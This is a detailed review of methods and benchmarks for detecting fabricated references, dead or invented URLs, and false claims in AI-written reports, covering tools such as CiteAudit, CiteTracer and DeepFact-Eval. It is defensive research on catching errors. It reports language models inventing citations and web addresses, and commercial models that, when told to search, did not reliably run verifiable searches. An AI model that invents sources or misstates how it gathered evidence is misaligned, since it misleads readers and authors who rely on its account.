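A reference that a search fails to find may still be real, because databases omit many books, reports and workshop papers, and new papers take time to appear. Naser counts a reference as fabricated if none of three databases matches it, so the totals probably include some real works. Kim and colleagues note that Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each lack papers that the others have. They recommend flagging a reference only if all the sources lack it or a record contradicts it, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person. The right sources also depend on the type of work. Tong and colleagues use different sources and rules for papers, books and web pages, and their F1 score fell by 8 points when they didn't.

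Adding more sources can introduce errors. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025) that Google Scholar uses papers' reference lists to create entries for works it has never found. Some of these works are real but exist only in print, and others never existed. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. That rule accepts real works that the databases omit, but it also accepts a fabricated reference once enough authors have copied it.

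### Dead and invented web addresses

Generated reports often cite web pages, which have no bibliographic record, but a program can test whether the address opens. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, between 5% and 18% of the addresses from ten models and agents failed to open. The researchers looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the page as dead if the archive had a copy and the address as invented if it didn't.

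An address that fails may lead to a dead page or may have been invented. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% of its addresses fail, but only 3.5% were invented, which suggests that it had found real pages through an outdated index. For Google's agent, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%. Four OpenAI models with simpler search had no dead pages, so every address that failed was invented. The researchers describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never copied also counts as invented, which inflates the rates.

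Their remedy is urlhealth, an 83-line program that performs the same two lookups. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so the models could replace bad addresses before finishing.

| Model | Failed addresses without urlhealth | With urlhealth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Between 10% and 20% of the addresses stayed "unknown", largely because websites blocked the program. The researchers opened a sample of 600 unknown addresses from an earlier run in an automated browser and found that 11% were dead. The remedy also works only if the model acts on the result. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged.

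### Correcting entries from the record

Most of the errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found in reference entries were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and made up only 1.8%. A database can supply a missing volume number or DOI, so the researchers built clibib, a program that takes an identifier or title and fetches the record through a server run for the reference manager Zotero.

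They tried using clibib in two ways. In the first, the model could call it while searching the web and writing the entry. In the second, the model finished its entry, code fetched the record and checked that the titles were similar, and the model then revised the entry with no other task. The second arrangement worked better. GPT-5 got 81.4% of fields right without clibib, 86.7% with the first arrangement and 92.5% with the second. The second arrangement also spoiled fewer fields that had been right, 1.0% compared with 4.3% for the first.

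The same server supplied much of the answer key, which could have inflated the gains. But the gains were larger in the subjects where the researchers had also compared the key with DBLP or PubMed, so the overlap is unlikely to explain them. Gaps in the databases are a bigger problem. About 11% of lookups in the first arrangement found nothing, rising to 18% for papers on AI, many of which are preprints or workshop papers. Lookups also rarely helped when the model had confused one paper with another. The second arrangement fully corrected only two of the 14 entries that mostly described another work.

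### Letting code write the reference

A model that revises an entry can still miscopy it. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, removes this risk with a system in which the model chooses a record and code copies it into the reference list. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full entries. With web search alone, 28.2% were perfect. When the model could search DBLP but typed the entries itself, 47.1% were perfect, and most of the others were incomplete. When code copied the DBLP record, 82.7% were perfect.

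DBLP was also the answer key, so a copied entry was always fully correct if the model chose the right paper. Copying by code prevents errors in the details, but the model still chose the wrong paper in 15.7% of cases, usually because the description fitted several.

Tay describes a preventive version of the same idea, which works while the writer model drafts its text. The system first retrieves papers from a database and gives each one a tag. The writer model may cite only by tag, so it might write that a daily walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points and add "[R1]". Code then checks that R1 is among the retrieved papers and replaces the tag with the full reference. If the tag matches nothing, the model has to try again. The model never writes an author, year or DOI, so it cannot invent one.

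This works when the system retrieves from a known collection, as academic search tools do. A chatbot that searches the open web can't easily use it, and it comes too late for a draft that already has a reference list.

Tay later ran a small, informal test on 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. An online checker matched 93, including 14 with minor errors such as a different year, and flagged the other seven as suspicious. All seven were real. Some lacked a DOI, and one title, "Cite Unseen", had become "Unseen". Code that copies a record also copies its mistakes, so a checker that compares the copy with a better record may raise a false alarm.

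A valid tag guarantees only that the system retrieved the paper. The writer model can still attach R1 to a finding it took from R2, or claim more than R1 supports, and no bibliographic record contains enough of the paper to reveal either error. Some references in KPMG's withdrawn report correctly identified real sources that did not fully support the passages citing them, so a perfect existence check would have passed them.

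## The view that an agent should search for every reference

Supporters of this view agree that the published record should settle whether a reference is correct, but they doubt that a program with fixed rules can reliably find the right record. A person who can't find a work in one database tries another, then perhaps the author's homepage, and will recognise the work even if the reference has a shortened name or a wrong word. They think an agent should do the same for every reference.

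### Why fixed rules fall short

Real reference lists are untidy. *citecheck* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing a manuscript's references, mentions incomplete entries, missing DOIs, inconsistent author names, and preprints later published in a journal or at a conference with different details.

Fixed rules have trouble even splitting such references into fields. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) compared three ways of reading references from PDFs. Rules alone extracted the author list correctly 85.6% of the time. When a language model reread the text, that rose to 98.2%. Showing the model a picture of the reference as well helped most with identifiers such as DOIs, raising their accuracy from 93.1% to 96.5%. A checker that misreads one author list in seven is likely to flag correct references as wrong.

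Strict rules also leave work for people. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a checker that uses no AI, partly because reviewers are often not allowed to use generative AI. The checker accepts a reference only if an online record matches it perfectly. Papers often have 30 to 100 or more references, and the checker leaves about 5 to 10 for a person to check. That person compares each one with the closest record to look for typing errors, then searches the web, and if that fails, looks up the cited pages in the journal volume or conference proceedings. Supporters of search agents want to automate these manual checks.

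### CiteAudit: cheap searches first

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking among several agents. A controlling model sends each reference through a fixed series of stages but never judges it. In the first stage, a model that can read images as well as text (Qwen3-VL-235B) goes through the PDF page by page and extracts each reference's title, authors, web address and venue (the journal or conference).

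The second stage compares each reference with stored references that the system has already verified. The program turns each reference into a list of numbers that represents its wording, then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical. If the score is at least 0.92, the reference passes without a search. This saves time when many papers cite the same works, but it could also let through an altered copy of a verified reference, because changing the year or one word of a long title may barely affect the score.

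If the memory has no match, the system searches Google and downloads the full content of the top five results. These might include an author's homepage or a university archive, where the agent can find works that the main databases omit. A judge, also run on Qwen, compares the reference with the search results. If nothing matches, the system searches Google Scholar and similar sources, and the judge makes a final decision.

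Scholarly search comes last because it is slow: scholarly sources limit how quickly a program can query them. In the researchers' tests, the full system took 2.3 seconds to check ten references. Without the web stage, every reference missing from the memory went to scholarly search, and the time rose to 18.4 seconds. Shi and colleagues list the price of using CiteAudit as zero, but that leaves out the cost of the high-end NVIDIA chips they ran it on.

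### The rule that every field must match

The judge's rule is a product of four terms:

real = T × A × U × V

The letters stand for the title, authors, web address and venue. Each is 1 if the field exactly matches the evidence and 0 otherwise. A single 0 makes the product 0, so a matching title can't make up for the wrong authors, although it can in the AtomGPT checker's weighted score.

The instructions that Shi and colleagues print for the judge are looser than the formula. They require the whole title and every author to match, but they allow a different year and many differences in venue, such as a preprint that later became a conference paper. This avoids many false alarms, but the instructions don't give the judge a DOI or web address to compare. Suppose again that Okafor and Lind's walking paper appeared in 2019, and that the draft dates it to 2021 and gives it the DOI of an article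 on knee surgery. A judge following these instructions would pass the reference.

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on 2,889 genuine references and 467 false ones collected from real papers. It caught all 467 false references but wrongly flagged 100 genuine ones, so its precision was 82%, meaning about one flag in six was wrong. The next most precise system in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, had a precision of 46% and caught 75% of the false references.

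Shi and colleagues also tested the judge's contribution by replacing it with exact text matching while keeping the searches. Precision fell from 86.1% (slightly above the figure in their main results) to 22.5%, because abbreviations and small typing errors now counted as mismatches. This supports using a model to interpret differences, but exact matching is the weakest rule-based approach, and bibtex-updater, a rule-based tool built by Kim and colleagues, raised few false alarms in their tests.

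In the same experiment, removing scholarly search lowered recall from 100% to 68.4%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to plausible fabrications that a general web search lets through. But in the procedure they describe, scholarly search only rechecks references that the web stage could not confirm. Removing it should therefore cause more false alarms, not more misses, unless the reduced system accepted every reference it could not resolve.

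### Twelve codes and a class for unresolved cases

Li and colleagues object to checkers that report only whether a work was found. Their system, CiteTracer, labels each reference "Real", "Potential" or "Hallucinated" and adds a code that shows what the checker found.

| Label | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real | R1 | The reference matches the record exactly |
| Real | R2 | Only the form differs, as with initials or an abbreviated venue |
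| Real | R3 | "Et al." replaces part of a long author list |
| Potential | P1 | An author's name appears in a variant form, such as "Kate" for "Katherine" |
| Potential | P2 | The source is not academic, such as a blog post or a software repository |
| Potential | P3 | No available source lists a minor detail, such as the volume or page numbers |
| Hallucinated | H1 | The title is wrong |
| Hallucinated | H2 | The authors are wrong |
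| Hallucinated | H3 | The venue is wrong |
| Hallucinated | H4 | The year is wrong |
| Hallucinated | H5 | The DOI or arXiv number doesn't work or leads to another paper |
| Hallucinated | H6 | An available source contradicts a minor detail |

The "Potential" label is for references that a person should look at. If no database lists a paper's page numbers, the checker has no evidence that the numbers in the reference are wrong. With only two labels, it would have to either report an error without evidence or approve a detail it never confirmed. The same invented page range can fall under P3 or H6, depending on whether any source lists the correct one.

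"Hallucinated" here covers both fabricated references and faulty ones, such as a real paper cited with a year that is off by one. The definition can affect which checker looks best. When Kim and colleagues changed how they scored real works cited inaccurately, a different checker came first.

### One faulty reference, step by step

The faulty walking reference shows how CiteTracer works. Suppose the draft lists the authors as "A. Okafor and B. Lind" and abbreviates the journal's name. The title is correct, but the draft gives the wrong year and the DOI of the knee surgery article.

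1. The extractor splits the reference into fields. It leaves missing details blank and would keep an "et al." so that later steps know the author list is incomplete.
2. The system checks its stored results and finds nothing. It then follows the DOI and retrieves the record for the knee surgery article.
3. It searches eight academic sources, including Crossref, PubMed and Semantic Scholar, and keeps up to five candidates from each. One is the 2019 walking paper. If these sources had found nothing useful, the system would have searched the general web.
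4. Fixed rules compare the reference with each candidate. If one matched every field in the reference, the system would accept the reference and stop. The knee surgery article matches only the DOI, and the walking paper has a different year and DOI.
5. A model examines the remaining differences. It decides that "A. Okafor" and the "Ada Okafor" in the record are the same person and that the journal abbreviation is harmless. The year and DOI do contradict the record.
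6. The system has a specialist judge for each of the three labels. Because of the contradictions, this reference goes to the judge for "Hallucinated", which reports a wrong year (H4) and a wrong identifier (H5) and gives the 2019 record as evidence.

The author can now correct both details, whereas the AtomGPT checker would have passed the reference. If the draft had differed from the record only in having "Kate Lind" instead of "Katherine Lind", CiteTracer would have sent the reference to the judge for "Potential" and given it the code P1.

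Li and colleagues use separate judges because they think each label needs a different standard of evidence. The judges should tolerate an abbreviated venue, flag a contradicted year, and neither approve nor flag page numbers that no source lists. They argue that a single judge applying all these standards could easily confuse them.

CiteTracer settles many references with fixed rules, although supporters present it as a system of agents. In tests on structured reference files, where the fields are already separate, the rules settled 61.7% without calling a model. Stored results and quick decisions about non-academic sources settled another 3.6%, and the remaining 34.7% went to the specialist judges. The system processed about one reference every two seconds, and the slowest cases spent most of their time waiting for outside databases.

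The searches matter too. Without the academic sources, the F1 score for real references fell from 97.0 to 31.4, because web pages rarely supplied the complete records that the matcher needs. Without web search, the score fell from 97.0 to 79.6. General web search was a useful backup but a poor substitute for bibliographic records.

### How well CiteTracer sorts references

Li and colleagues built a test set of 2,450 references. Some were genuine, copied exactly or with harmless changes in form. The rest had a variant name or an invented or altered detail. The set covered every code except P2. CiteTracer labeled 2,390 references correctly (97.55%).

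This table shows the percentage of references in each class that CiteTracer and GPT-5.5, the strongest chatbot in the comparison, labelled correctly.

| Correct label | CiteTracer, structured files | GPT-5.5, structured files | CiteTracer, PDFs | GPT-5.5, PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 94.3% | 93.6% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Potential | 100% | 28.8% | 100% | 15.9% |
| Hallucinated | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 90.0% |

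CiteTracer did about as well as GPT-5.5 on genuine references in structured files but worse on those in PDFs, where it failed to pass 92 of 1,015, compared with 58 for GPT-5.5. It labelled 69 of the 92 "Hallucinated" and the other 23 "Potential". Its main advantages were catching wrong details in PDFs and recognising unresolved cases.

The advantage on unresolved cases depends partly on how Li and colleagues built the test. GPT-5.5 recognised 78% of the variant names in structured files but only 3.9% of the P3 cases. Li and colleagues invented the details in the P3 cases and confirmed that none of their sources could verify them. A checker that called such a detail false would be right, but its answer would count as wrong because the evidence could not justify it. That standard is reasonable for a checker whose flags may harm an author, but it is also the standard CiteTracer was designed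 to follow.

The comparison with existing tools is less useful for deciding between agents and fixed rules. Hallucinator, a program that queries twelve bibliographic sources, caught only 24.5% of the "Hallucinated" references in structured files. But it judges references only by their title and authors, and about two-thirds of those references had their error in another field. A rule-based program could compare the other fields too.

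### References that conferences rejected

Li and colleagues also tested CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated. Of these, 807 came from 647 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected without review in 2026. CiteTracer labelled 796 of these references "Hallucinated" and 11 "Potential". The other 150 came from 41 papers submitted to an unnamed conference, and CiteTracer labelled 133 "Hallucinated" and 17 "Potential". Overall, it labelled 97.1% of the references "Hallucinated" and none as real.

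This set has no genuine references, so it can't measure false alarms. A program that labelled every reference "Hallucinated" would have scored 100%. The set also includes only fabrications the organisers had already caught, which may be easier to spot than those they missed. The references that CiteTracer flagged correctly averaged 2.24 types of error each, so the checker often had more than one chance to detect a problem.

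ICLR could provide some of the missing evidence. According to Kim and colleagues, the conference used an automated reference checker in 2026 and reported a significant rate of false alarms. The genuine references that the checker wrongly flagged would be a useful test for CiteTracer.

### Problems with CiteAudit's comparison

Shi and colleagues ran a second test on 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 false ones that they made by altering real entries. GPT-5.2 caught 2,284 of the false references and flagged none of the genuine ones. On the real-world set, it wrongly flagged 1,380 genuine references, or 48% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, wrongly flagged 94% of the genuine references in the second test and 26% in the real-world set.

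Shi and colleagues say the models behave consistently relative to each other across the two sets, and they take this as a sign that their altered references resemble natural errors. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 undercut that claim.

The other four general-purpose models have the opposite problem. Their results are almost too consistent, since each model wrongly flagged nearly the same percentage of genuine references in one test as in the other.

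| Model | Generated test | Real-world test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.21% | 26.20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.62% | 10.59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.20% | 38.21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25% | 14.26% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would typically produce differences of about one percentage point, even if a model's underlying error rate stayed the same. One such match would be unremarkable, but four are surprising, especially when two other models changed so much. This is a good reason for another team to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the comparison, although it doesn't show that anything went wrong.

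CiteAudit's system caught all 2,500 false references in the generated set, including 500 in which the error was in a field such as the venue, year or identifier. A judge that followed the instructions printed in the paper should have passed at least those in which only the year was wrong. One possible explanation is that the system used stricter instructions than the printed ones.

### Did the chatbots search?

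Neither paper says whether the chatbots in its main comparison had access to search. If they didn't, the comparison is mostly between a system that can look references up and models working from memory. It would then be weak evidence on whether a specialised system is better than an ordinary chatbot with the same access to the web.

Shi and colleagues looked into why the commercial models performed so poorly. They tried the models through web interfaces that showed some of the reasoning, and told them to look for outside evidence. The models did not reliably run searches that the researchers could verify, and it was often unclear where their evidence came from. This fits Rao and Callison-Burch's conclusion that models with search still rely on memory. But Shi and colleagues' observation is informal, and it doesn't establish what tools the models had in the main tests.

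The need to search for every reference is one of the better arguments for a specialised system. A controlling program can require each search and record the results, so that an author can see the evidence behind a flag. A user who tells a chatbot to search can't be sure that it will. *CiteCheck* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named citecheck, did at least tell its web-enabled comparison models to search for every reference and not to rely on memory alone.

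### When more searching causes more false alarms

Kim and colleagues let a model choose how to search, with up to five lookups for each reference. With access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, GPT-5.1 raised its recall from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match, even though another database might have listed the work.

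When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could choose whether to use bibtex-updater, its recall rose from 91.6% to 99.0%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 16.1% to 43.1%. The two Sonnet tests took place about four months apart, so changes to the model's online service may account for some of the difference. The GPT-5.1 tests took place at the same time as each other and showed a change in the same direction, though the increase in false alarms was much smaller.

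The researchers got better results by running bibtex-updater on every reference and sending only the uncertain cases to a model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this caught 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. With GPT-5.1, the figures were 97.4% and 3.9%. The false alarm rate was about two percentage points higher on another part of the test set. Like the results for bibtex-updater alone, these are a best case. When false references are rare, a false alarm rate of 4% can produce more wrong flags than right ones, so Kim and colleagues still want a person to review every flag.

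These results favour combining the two approaches over having an agent search freely for every reference. The rules can settle the easy cases with little computation, and the agent can search further for the references that the rules can't settle. CiteTracer already works much like this. An agent used this way must not treat one failed search as proof that a work doesn't exist.

An agent that opens web pages could do more than confirm bibliographic details. The web agent in CiteAudit ("You Cited It, But Did You Read It?") downloads whole pages, perhaps sometimes including the paper itself, but the judge uses them only to compare the details of the reference. If Okafor and Lind had studied swimmers and a draft cited their paper for a claim about walking, CiteAudit would still pass the reference as long as its bibliographic details were correct.

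## The view that an agent should test claims against the wider literature

People check references mostly to find out whether they can believe the text. Supporters of this view consider a reference a rough indication of that, so they want the checker to test what the document says, including the sentences that cite nothing.

Checking whether references exist, instead of whether claims are true, can mislead in either direction. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a generated financial report that correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. An existence check would flag that sentence, although a truth check would pass it. A reference check also can't catch a false sentence that has no reference, such as KPMG's description of the Emirates robot.

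Citations can also be a poor guide to which sentences are accurate. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compared biographies by Perplexity, a search engine that writes cited answers, with Wikipedia. Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those it didn't.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) add that many uncited sentences in deep research reports combine information from several documents, so no single source could confirm them. They also argue that a cited source can match the report's claim exactly and still be outdated, disputed or chosen because it supports the claim.

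A checker can judge both whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026) prompts a model to make the first judgment using only the cited source, and then the second using all the evidence collected.

### Splitting a text into small claims

The first automatic truth checks of long texts worked on very small claims. When Min and colleagues published FActScore in May 2023, a sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A single verdict on such a sentence would hide the mixture. They therefore split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated

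score = facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ all facts in the text.

ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and has a model judge it. The best variants estimated a writer model's average score to within two percentage points. This is weaker evidence that they can reliably check a single document, because false alarms and misses can cancel out in an average.

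The score rests on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These roughly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia but often fail for research reports, because studies disagree and a wrong figure in the main conclusion matters more than a wrong date in the background.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia. A model splits the text into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and discards irrelevant ones. It then runs a series of searches for each remaining claim and judges the claim from the snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows under each result.

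Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE split text into too many claims. It extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim, and it turned a remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, so one error could count several times. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, searches Google for each one, and gives a model the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Human judges preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the model.

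Search snippets are the weak point because they often contain too little evidence to settle a claim. Song and colleagues gave people 320 claims with the search results that VeriScore would use. They judged 55% of the claims supported and fewer than 3% contradicted, and couldn't decide about the other 42%. For example, VeriScore failed to confirm the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period. VeriScore labels every claim it can't confirm "unsupported", so that label often means only that ten snippets didn't contain enough evidence to confirm the claim.

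### What a claim can lose when a program splits it

Suppose a report says that common variants of the gene CHEK2 are not associated with breast cancer. A Swedish study of about 1,600 patients and 1,500 other women found no convincing association for these variants, which supports the sentence. A splitter, which breaks a report into separate claims, might shorten the sentence to "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer". Without the limit to common variants, the claim is false, because a rare variant of the gene is known to raise the risk.

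The shortened claim is an actual entry in SciFact, a set of scientific claims that researchers use to test checkers, where it is labeled as supported by the Swedish study. Huang and colleagues found the mistake when their agent's verdict differed from the label.

Splitting a claim can also remove the link between two facts. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation without testing whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

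But checking a sentence as a whole can miss a problem with one part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system sometimes treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of them. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from SciFact that combines three findings about nerve cells. Strong evidence for two of them hid a problem with the third, and the model reached the right verdict only after judging the third separately.

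Newer methods try to split claims without losing context. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to each extracted fact and checks them together. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) looks for evidence for each part of a claim but scores that evidence against the full claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a practical test, under which a missing detail matters if adding it would change the verdict. By that test, a splitter must keep the words "common variants" in the CHEK2 claim but could drop the number of patients.

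### How DeepFact-Eval checks a sentence

DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, gives one verdict on each sentence as it stands in the report. A sentence is "contradictory" if reliable evidence contradicts any part of it, and "inconclusive" if nothing contradicts it but some part remains unresolved. It is "supported" only if every part is supported.

The agent works in five stages:

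1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence means. VeriScore's extractor, by contrast, mostly sees a few neighbouring sentences.
2. It plans up to five search queries, worded differently so that they bring in a range of documents.
3. It searches Google and retrieves the documents, and a cheaper model summarises each one.
4. It writes detailed questions for each document and looks for the answers there. A summary of a trial might give the average effect but leave out who took part, which could decide whether the sentence is right.
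5. It judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it returns to the second stage with new queries. After at most two rounds, it gives a verdict and its reasons.

A sentence can therefore trigger up to ten searches, and the agent keeps at most 40 sources. The fourth stage is the main difference from SAFE and VeriScore, which use only the search snippets.

### A sentence with three parts

One sentence in the researchers' test came from a generated report on evaluating research agents. According to the sentence, the DeepResearcher system's developers tested it on "multi-hop" question sets, including NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and used a model to judge the answers. Answering a multi-hop question, such as where a film's director was born, requires facts from more than one place.

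The sentence claims that the developers used these sets, that the sets are multi-hop, and that a model judged the answers. The agent can tell from the rest of the report that the sentence belongs to a list of tests for research agents. A search for DeepResearcher's evaluation should find the DeepResearcher paper, and the summary should name the question sets. If the summary leaves out the grading method, the agent can find it by asking a detailed question about the paper. These steps settle which sets the developers used and whether a model judged the answers.

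Checking the second claim requires a different question, and perhaps a different document. NQ (Natural Questions) is a dataset whose questions can usually be answered with one fact, so the sentence is wrong to call it multi-hop. Under the researchers' rule, this error makes the whole sentence contradictory.

DeepFact-Eval passed the sentence. Its stated reasons cover the question sets and the model judge but not whether NQ is multi-hop. Reading the sentence in context didn't ensure that the agent tested every part of it. A checker that split the sentence into separate claims would at least have listed "NQ is a multi-hop question set" as a claim to check.

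The agent made a different mistake when checking a claim that some researchers had proposed training special models to score long texts. It found a paper that described another team's work that way and accepted the description, but that team had used existing language models as judges. To find the error, the agent would have had to follow the paper's reference and read the original.

### How often it is right

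Huang and colleagues tested the agent on DeepFact-Bench, a collection of sentences from deep research reports. The test portion has 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as public health and control theory. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the sentences. They counted both contradictory and inconclusive sentences as unsupported. They ran all the checkers in the table below on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

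They report precision and recall for supported sentences. The table converts these into false alarms and errors caught, and the figures for errors caught are approximate.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences wrongly flagged | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | about 77% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 80% |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 22% |
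| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 77% |

DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, almost entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. SAFE caught about as many of the unsupported sentences. GPT Researcher, an open-source deep research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, passed nearly everything, which they attribute to its accepting sources that were merely on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval was 14.3 points more accurate than GPT Researcher because it caught far more errors.

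SAFE judges small claims, and part of its trouble is that the researchers counted a sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed. Suppose a checker correctly passes 80% of true claims and a true sentence contains four. If its mistakes are independent, it will pass the whole sentence only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. SAFE's actual figure was also 41%. The rule is reasonable, since one false claim makes a sentence false, but it means that even a fairly good checker of small claims will flag many true sentences.

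The answer key may favour DeepFact-Eval. Experts working alone had correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers, so Huang and colleagues had them review the arguments of three successive agents and revise their labels when an agent made the better argument. Two of the three agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, and neither SAFE nor GPT Researcher was among them. The experts could reject a bad argument, but they were more likely to notice evidence that DeepFact-Eval had found than evidence it had missed.

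Results on other teams' test sets are therefore useful. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels on 84.6% of claims in SciFact, 82% in Factcheck-Bench and 55% in ExpertQA. Huang and colleagues then reviewed disagreements and concluded that many of the labels were wrong or debatable, as with CHEK2. They estimate the agent's real accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%. But they didn't review cases where the agent and the label agreed, so the review could only raise the score. The estimate also counts in the agent's favour some cases that the experts couldn't resolve.

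One disputed SciFact claim is that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports it, but the agent called the claim false because newer studies, with longer follow-up, had found more cardiovascular disease among people taking the medication. A reader would want to know about those studies, and a checker that opened only the 2011 paper would have missed them. However, the newer findings include conditions such as high blood pressure, which is not a serious event like a heart attack, so they support adding a caveat more clearly than they support calling the claim false. The *CompareDR* prompt guards against this kind of mistake by telling the model to preserve a claim's conditions and not to treat evidence gathered under different conditions as establishing a contradiction.

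### More than a dollar per sentence

The obvious objection is cost. DeepFact-Eval processes about half a million tokens for each sentence, which cost $1.16 at OpenAI's December 2025 prices. Huang and colleagues note that a single report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and checking 300 sentences would cost about $350. The older method is much cheaper. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 whole responses with VeriScore, about $2.60 each, though those responses were much shorter than a research report.

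Huang and colleagues offer a cheaper variant that checks related sentences together, so that they share searches and documents.

| Version | Cost per sentence | Accuracy | Supported sentences wrongly flagged | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | $1.16 | 83.4% | 12% | about 77% |
| Groups of five | $0.30 | 77.9% | 12% | about 62% |
| Groups of ten | $0.21 | 76.3% | 11% | about 56% |

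They describe the loss in quality as minor. Accuracy falls by 5.5 points with groups of five and 7.1 with groups of ten, but the whole loss consists of missed errors. With groups of ten, the agent passes more than 40% of the unsupported sentences. That could be acceptable for a first screening, but it is too many for an author to treat a clean result as clearance to publish.

Spending more on search doesn't make every agent more accurate. A larger search budget raised GPT Researcher's cost per sentence from $0.18 to $0.28, but its accuracy slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%. A better model did help DeepFact-Eval, which reached 87.2% with GPT-5, compared with 72.5% with the smaller, freely available Qwen3-32B.

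Another way to save money is to check fewer sentences. To limit the experts' workload, Huang and colleagues rated every sentence from 1 to 5 for its importance to the report's argument. They then drew about 40 per report, mostly 4s and 5s, and favoured those that a simpler agent had already flagged. Running the full version of DeepFact-Eval on that many sentences would cost about $46. Checking the important sentences thoroughly seems a better use of a limited budget than a shallow check of everything, although an unimportant sentence can still contain an embarrassing error.

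### An agent that checks commercial reports

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent in *DeepResearchEval* to compare commercial deep research systems. It divides a report into segments and picks out publicly verifiable statements, especially those with numbers, dates, events, places or people. It then searches the web for evidence on each statement, cited or not. It can take up to 30 turns per segment, with up to ten searches or page visits per turn. The team gives no cost per statement but lists the cost of the whole evaluation as a limitation.

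The agent labels each statement "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". Its instructions reserve "Unknown" for statements with too little evidence, including those that are partly correct and partly unverifiable. A statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content is "Wrong".

The agent doesn't always distinguish these cases. One report said that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced equipment and had moved on to mass production at 5 nanometres. The agent confirmed the first part and found no reliable source for the second. It should have chosen "Unknown" under its instructions, but it chose "Wrong".

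To test the labels, four experts judged 80 statements. They agreed with the agent 73% of the time when "Wrong" and "Unknown" were treated as one label. A human reviewer, assisted by GPT-5.2, then went over 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 14. In one of these, the agent caught an error that the expert had missed. A report had given the computing time used to train the model DeepSeek-V3 as "2,788M" hours, a thousand times the correct figure of 2.788M.

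The reviewer sometimes judged the agent by whether a source supported a claim rather than whether the claim was true. One report said that basic AI systems for sorting patients by urgency cost $50,000 to $200,000. The agent found a page with exactly that range, but it answered "Unknown" because other pages gave different ranges for AI in healthcare. The reviewer called this too strict because a source gave the figure. One source is enough to show that a claim has support, but the agent's caution seems defensible if the aim is to check whether the claim is true.

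Wang and colleagues ran the agent on 900 reports, 100 from each of nine systems.

| System | Statements checked per report | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 77% | 5% |
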